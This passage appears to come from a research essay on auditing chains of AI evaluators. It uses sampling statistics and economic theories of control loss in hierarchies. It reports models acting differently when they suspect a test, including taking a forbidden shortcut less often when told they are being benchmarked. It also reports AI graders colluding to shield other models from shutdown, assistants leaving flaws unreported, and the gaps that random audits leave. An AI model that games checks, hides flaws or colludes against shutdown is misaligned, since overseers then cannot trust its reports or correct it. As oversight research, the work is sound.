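| Standard correction for the number of tests | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |

REUSE accepted no useless or harmful changes, while such changes made up as much as 20.7% of those accepted under the other rules. Still, accepting the best-scoring candidate produced an equally good final system, and the test set overstated that system's improvement by less than half a point. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* likewise notes that researchers who studied the heavily reused ImageNet and Kaggle tests found less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts. REUSE seems most useful where a single bad change does lasting damage, such as when one evaluator replaces another.

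REUSE's guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the labels. If the experts share a blind spot with the system, REUSE will certify changes that exploit it. And a search that receives only "accepted" or "rejected" can't use the experts' explanations of what went wrong, which are often the most valuable part of an audit.

### Audits in real recursive systems

An early recursive system included both subtask ratings and a direct check of the final result. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered a whole book. People wrote and compared summaries for individual steps, and they didn't need to have read the book because the input to each step was short.

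For the final check, the researchers paid people to read 40 recent books in full. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's on a scale from 1 to 7. Human summaries averaged about 6. The best model's summaries got a 6 around 5% of the time and a 5 around 15% of the time. Many read more like lists of events than coherent accounts.

Current models summarize books far better, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the design is still good. Judging one step at a time gave the model a usable training signal, but establishing how good the final summaries were required people who had read the books. That check was practical because a person can read a book in days, whereas the same check on a large body of alignment research might take years.

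Peer grading, where students mark one another's work, offers some evidence on how few checks a system needs. Instructors can reward students for agreeing with one another, but students can agree without reading carefully, for instance by all giving high marks to neat handwriting. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) proved in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that schemes based on agreement can't rule this out when graders can coordinate on signals that take little effort to observe.

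In a simpler scheme, a teaching assistant regrades a random share of the work. Students earn a reward for matching the assistant on those items and a fixed reward for everything else. This scheme gave stronger incentives with fewer checks than a large class of schemes that also rewarded agreement between students.

Suppose careful reading raises a student's chance of matching the teaching assistant from 50% to 90%, and the assistant checks 10% of the work. Careful reading is then worthwhile if the reward for a match exceeds 25 times the effort, since 0.1 × 0.4 × 25 = 1. If the assistant checks less of the work, the reward must be larger. The scheme also depends on students not knowing which items the assistant will check.

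By analogy, rewarding AI evaluators for agreeing with each other may be worse than rewarding them only for agreeing with a few expert labels. The analogy is limited because the proof concerns graders who weigh effort against reward, and training may shape a model's habits in other ways.

### What a random sample misses

Auditing subtasks separately misses faults that exist only between them. If a queen dies in one chapter and gives a speech in a later one, an auditor who checks each chapter's summary on its own will find both accurate and miss the contradiction. Auditors therefore also need to examine some evaluations from start to finish.

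Experts will also be unable to judge some of the items they sample. Suppose they check 300 subtasks, approve 270 and can't decide about 30. If auditors leave out the 30, they have shown only that the chain does well on questions experts can answer. If they count all 30 as possible errors, the upper bound on the error rate rises to about 13%. Neither result is satisfying, but the higher bound better reflects what the audit has established. For fuzzy questions about alignment research, the undecided share could be much larger, and some of the approvals could be wrong too.

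Random checks are unlikely to catch rare disasters unless the sample is very large. If a model does something catastrophic in one task out of 100,000, then 300 random checks have a 0.3% chance of including an example. Ruling out that rate with 95% confidence would take 300,000 checks with no catastrophes. At the same rate, a model that handles a million tasks a day would cause an average of ten catastrophes daily.

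Auditors can establish a lower limit on the the failure rate if they know which tasks are dangerous. Suppose only 1% of tasks give a model enough access to cause a disaster. If experts spend all 300 checks on those tasks and find nothing, they have shown that fewer than 1% of them go wrong, which is fewer than one in 10,000 of all tasks. This requires a reliable way to identify the dangerous tasks, and the limit is still ten times higher than one in 100,000.

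### Models that suspect a test

All of these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way whether or not anyone is checking. In 96% of runs of one UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let people catch bad behaviour are weakening, some of them faster than expected.

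A model can suspect a test without acting on the suspicion. In its own audits, Anthropic tried to measure how often models do act on it by examining their internal activity. For Mythos 5.2, it found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model was treating the situation as a test and letting this affect a substantive choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that estimate, nobody can tell how far to adjust the audit's results.

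In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. The model took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the effect is real, an audit that looks like a test could measure a rate of 7% when the true rate is 34%, and a larger sample would make people more confident in the wrong figure without correcting it.

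Safety tests can also make a model look worse than it is in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. A correct description of the test's purpose substantially improved its performance, and an incorrect one substantially lowered it. So some models may fail a test because they have guessed its purpose wrongly.

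Auditors can avoid much of this by randomly sampling real work after the model has finished it, because the model then can't predict which items they will check. For a chain of evaluators, they would sample the verdicts used to train the next model, not a special set of audit questions. However, experts would find mistakes only after the chain had used them, so developers would have to hold back each new model until the audit was complete and be willing to retrain it if the experts found too much wrong.

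## What control loss in human hierarchies suggests

Companies and government offices had a version of this problem long before AI. The person at the top can't watch everybody, so managers watch the staff and other managers watch the managers. Reports pass upwards through people who may misunderstand them or have reasons to slant them. Writers on AI oversight also make this comparison. Yudkowsky, for example, called Christiano's scheme a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy".

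Economists came to the subject by asking why very large organisations lose touch with events on the ground, as many people believe they do. *Incentives in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee, 2009) explains that standard economic theory does not easily explain this. In the simplest theory, an owner could collect everyone's information, make every decision and send out instructions without any managers.

Scholars of government asked whether officials who receive an order through a chain of command still do what their leaders intended. The economist Gordon Tullock compared passing orders down the chain to a game of "whispering down the lane". According to the economics website Econlib, he expected errors to grow exponentially with the number of people in the chain and the complexity of the message.

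*A Theory of Bureaucracy* (Downs, 1964) argues that officials distort both the reports they send up and the orders they pass down, and that these distortions often accumulate from level to level. Leaders then get an overly optimistic picture that reflects their own preconceptions. In a tall enough hierarchy, junior officials may spend much of their time on work unrelated to the leaders' goals. Downs thought leaders therefore need some channels that look wasteful, such as a second source for the same report or a way around the middle levels. Expert audits provide such a channel in a chain of AI evaluators.

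### How much of an order survives

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, turned the idea into a formula. Let α be the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. A firm with *n* levels has *n* − 1 handovers, so if α is the same at each one, the fraction that survives is

α^(*n*−1)

With five levels and an α of 0.9, about 66% (0.9⁴) of the original intention gets through, and the missing 34% is the *control loss*. The independent-error model of a chain of verdicts uses the same arithmetic, but it multiplies the chances that each verdict is right, while α measures how much of an intention passes from one level to the next.

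Williamson's evidence came from the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and drawings along a chain. In one chain, a drawing of an owl became a recognisable cat after eighteen people had each copied the previous version. People were often satisfied that they had passed on everything important. *Communication and its constraints on the structure of organisations* describes a similar experiment with spoken information, in which some distortions had exactly the opposite of the required effect.

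Williamson thought that control loss would occur even if everyone wanted the same thing, and that conflicting aims would make it worse. Limited attention also contributes, because a fully occupied manager can learn about a new division only by giving up some detail about the old ones.

To see how this limits a firm's size, let each manager have *s* subordinates. The bottom level then has *s*^(*n*−1) workers, who produce only as much as (α*s*)^(*n*−1) perfectly directed ones. If *P* is the value of a perfectly directed worker's output after the cost of materials, *w* is a worker's wage, and each level earns β times as much as the level below, then

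profit = *P*(α*s*)^(*n*−1) − *w* Σ *s*^(*i*−1) β^(*n*−*i*)

where the sum runs over all the levels, from *i* = 1 at the top to *i* = *n* at the bottom. Suppose every manager has five subordinates, β is 1.5, α is 0.9, and a perfectly directed worker produces three times a worker's wage:

| Levels | Workers at the bottom | Share of intentions that survives | Profit, as a multiple of one worker's wage |
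|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 | 81% | 26 |
| 5 | 625 | 66% | 340 |
| 7 | 15,625 | 53% | 2,595 |
| 8 | 78,125 | 48% | 501 |
| 9 | 390,625 | 43% | −53,571 |

Seven levels are best. An eighth would multiply the workforce by five and destroy most of the profit.

But the answer is extremely sensitive to α. If α were 0.95, the best firm would have fifteen levels and about six billion workers, more than the world has. The model explains why there might be a limit, but finding that limit requires a very accurate value for α, which Williamson took as given. Anyone calculating a safe number of levels for recursive evaluation would have the same difficulty.

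### Whether losses can only accumulate

Williamson assumed that no level recovers what an earlier level lost. van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, defend this assumption by arguing that a copy can't be more faithful than its original. That is true if each level sees only the message from the level before. But a manager who visits the factory can learn what the reports left out, just as someone grading a novel can open the manuscript.

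They also simulated how control changes over time. A boss with a slightly wrong picture of the organisation requests slightly wrong information. The answer makes the picture worse, so the next request is worse too, even though nobody cheats or slacks. In eight of ten runs, control collapsed suddenly at an unpredictable point within 100 rounds of decisions, and it collapsed in the other two when they were run for longer.

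This resembles recursive evaluation over several generations more closely than Williamson's fixed α does. Evaluators who no longer notice a kind of flaw won't ask the next assistant to look for it. But the result depends heavily on how much poor requests are assumed to reduce answer quality. In an earlier version of the simulation, answer quality fell in proportion to request quality, and control varied without collapsing. van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn considered this unrealistic and made poor requests reduce answer quality disproportionately. They acknowledge that the model doesn't prove anything, so "inevitability" is a strong word for the paper's title.

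### Supervision at unpredictable times

Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, tried to explain what causes control loss. In their model, people work because a supervisor might check on them and withhold pay for time they didn't work. They found that the limit on a firm's size depends on whether employees know when someone is checking.

Suppose an owner can keep ten people working reasonably hard by checking on them at random. Each of those ten can supervise ten more in the same way, and so on at each level below. People at every level face the same chance of a check and the same penalty, so they work equally hard no matter how many levels there are. As long as the owner earns more by supervising than by doing a worker's job, the firm can grow without limit.

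If employees know when someone is watching, they work only during those hours. Keeping ten people busy all day then takes ten full days of supervision, and somebody must supervise the supervisors for just as long, so the owner soon runs out of time.

Economists disagree about how far the result holds. Mookherjee describes later models in which firms can grow without limit even though nobody can observe supervisors' effort directly. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn think the result needs implausible assumptions and say that a 1981 paper by Camacho and White refuted it mathematically.

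Still, the predictability of checks matters for AI too. In peralice's small experiment, Claude Fable 5.2 broke the rules much less often when it was told the task was part of a benchmark. Adding levels of supervision won't help much if the models at every level behave well only when they recognise a check.

In *Incentives and Loss of Control in an Optimal Hierarchy*, Qian (1994) treats effort, wages, the number of subordinates per manager and the number of levels as design choices. An employee whom a supervisor checks one time in ten must earn ten times the cost of the effort, because an employee who shirks loses the wage only one time in ten. A manager with more subordinates checks each one less often, so each must be paid more.

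Qian's model also multiplies the firm's output by the effort of every manager in the chain. If people can work only fully or not at all, the best firm makes everyone work fully and has no maximum size. If nobody reaches full effort, the small shortfalls multiply and limit the firm's size. Mookherjee objects that the model doesn't explain why a supervisor's shortfall should reduce output beyond its effect on the people below. In recursive evaluation it often would, because the upper levels combine answers as well as check them, and combining them badly can make the verdict wrong even when every answer from below is right.

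### Supervisors who collude

Calvo and Wellisz assumed that supervisors report honestly. Jean Tirole's 1986 model, which Mookherjee sets out in detail, drops this assumption. It has an owner, a supervisor and a worker, and the worker knows whether a job is easy or hard. A worker with an easy job can take it slowly and pretend it is hard, so the owner has to offer a bonus for full effort. The supervisor sometimes finds proof that a job is easy, which saves the owner the bonus. The supervisor can hide this proof but can't forge it.

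Suppose the bonus is worth $100 to the worker. A supervisor on a fixed salary loses nothing by hiding the proof, so the worker can offer $50 for silence and both will gain. To prevent this, the owner can pay the supervisor at least $100 for each proof, or cut the bonus and accept less effort from the worker. Paying for proof makes the supervisor's income depend on luck, so a supervisor who dislikes risk will want higher average pay. The owner may still do better with a supervisor than without one, because even a colluding supervisor will report proof that a job is hard, since that helps the worker.

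The AI equivalent of hidden proof is a flaw that an assistant notices but doesn't mention. Such omissions are much harder to check than false claims, as in Tirole's model. Developers could reward assistants for each reported flaw that turns out to be real, which is roughly what Tirole's owner does. They could also bring in outside auditors, which Kofman and Lawarrée added to the model in 1993 to cross-check internal auditors who may be colluding with workers.

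The supervisor in Tirole's model colludes only when bribed, but in Potter and colleagues' experiments, AI graders protected other models from shutdown without being offered anything. Lowering the stakes might not stop that kind of collusion, and nobody knows how large a reward would be needed to stop it.

### Approval in series and in parallel

Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, considered evaluators who are honest but fallible. In what they called a hierarchy, a project needs approval from one evaluator after another. In a *polyarchy*, any one of them can approve it. Suppose there are 50 good projects and 50 bad ones, and each evaluator independently approves 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. The average numbers of mistakes are:

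| Arrangement | Good projects rejected | Bad projects approved |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 10 | 10 |
| Two in series, both must approve | 18 | 2 |
| Two in parallel, either can approve | 2 | 18 |

Every arrangement makes 20 mistakes, but of very different kinds. Series approval makes sense for deciding whether to release a model that might be dangerous, because a wrong approval could do far more harm than a delay. But longer series quickly reject more good projects, and eight of these evaluators in series would approve only 17% of them. If the second evaluator always makes the same mistakes as the first, requiring its approval doesn't change any decisions.

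Csaszar (2012), in *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance*, tested the theory on more than 150,000 stock-picking decisions by 609 mutual funds. Csaszar used analysts' descriptions to determine how many managers had to agree before a fund bought a stock, and later returns to identify bad stocks the funds had bought and good ones they had passed over. Funds that required more agreement bought fewer stocks, including fewer bad ones, and passed over more good ones, as the theory predicts. This is good evidence about committees, but it doesn't show what happens to information as it passes through several levels of management.

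Sah and Stiglitz also predicted that people screen less strictly when they know a superior will check their choices. A middle manager with more superiors should therefore pass more borderline ideas upwards. Reitzig and Maciejovsky (2015), in *Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm*, found the opposite in a consumer goods company. They analysed 9,765 employee suggestions, which middle managers could either stop or pass up for consideration across the company. Managers in more hierarchical business units passed up fewer, even after the researchers adjusted for unit size and many features of the ideas and managers. But the managers came from only three business units, so other differences between those units could explain the result.

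A laboratory experiment gave some idea of the cause. Sixty students played employees who had to choose which of ten ideas to forward to one or two simulated superiors. They could examine at most six of the ideas closely. They became much less willing to forward ideas when they believed their efforts gave them little control over the outcome. Fear of criticism for forwarding bad ideas had little effect.

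An extra level can therefore do damage before it judges anything, by changing what the people below choose to report. Any AI assistant that decides what to send upwards can create the same blind spot, even though there is no particular reason to expect it to feel discouraged. Auditors should therefore sample the items it dropped as well as those it reported.

### Where the comparison breaks down

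Some of these losses needn't occur between AI models. Bartlett's subjects couldn't pass on an exact copy of what they had seen or heard, but a model can attach the complete original to its report. Information is lost again when the report goes to a person who has time to read only one page, because an assistant then has to decide what to leave out.

Salaries and promotions don't carry over to AI models either. Downs described "climbers", officials who seek power, income and prestige and so have obvious reasons to tell superiors what they want to hear. A model has no career, but training can make it more inclined to side with its grader, as in the o3 run that Højmark and colleagues studied. A grader that favors good news could therefore receive overly positive reports, as the head of a government department does.

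Unlike employers, developers can also give a model the same case a thousand times without it remembering earlier attempts, plant errors to see whether it reports them, and restore an older version if a new one is worse. This should make α much easier to measure than in a company, and retraining may raise α.

Sah (1991) discusses a theorem showing that enough unreliable components can form a completely reliable system, but considers it of little use for organisations because it requires infinitely many components, at infinite cost. Repeating a check with extra copies of a model costs far less than repeating it with extra employees, so expense is a weaker objection for AI.

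The bigger obstacle is that copies make the same mistakes. Even different frontier models shared many errors in Hossain and colleagues' tests, and copies of one model presumably share more. People with different training and experience are more likely to notice one another's errors. A fault in a model's training can also affect every position its copies fill, while a bad manager usually harms only one department.

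Another difference is that all the levels in Williamson's firm exist at once, so the owner can inspect the work. In a chain of model generations, the original graders may have left by the time anyone doubts the latest evaluator, and only their recorded verdicts remain. Developers can avoid part of this problem by keeping the old models and bringing experts back to judge new work, but they have to plan for it.

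The most important difference is that Williamson assumed superiors are normally more competent than their subordinates, while recursive evaluation is meant for people who remain in charge of models that are much better than they are at the work.

Companies have a mild version of this problem whenever specialists know more than their boss. *Organizational Diseconomies of Scale* (McAfee and McMillan, 1990) models an owner who knows less than the managers about what the firm can do. The managers profit from their extra knowledge, and the owner can recover some of that profit only by running the firm less efficiently. How much efficiency is lost depends partly on how many levels the hierarchy has. People overseeing more capable models might have to make a similar sacrifice, for example by discarding useful code because nobody can verify it.

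An owner can eventually see whether the firm made money, but people may never find out whether a model's answer to a fuzzy question was right. The closest human parallel is what Downs called a bureau, a large organisation whose output mostly has no market price, so its leaders can't use profit to judge it. Downs expected bureaus to become more efficient as they aged, but also to focus less on doing their job well and more on surviving.
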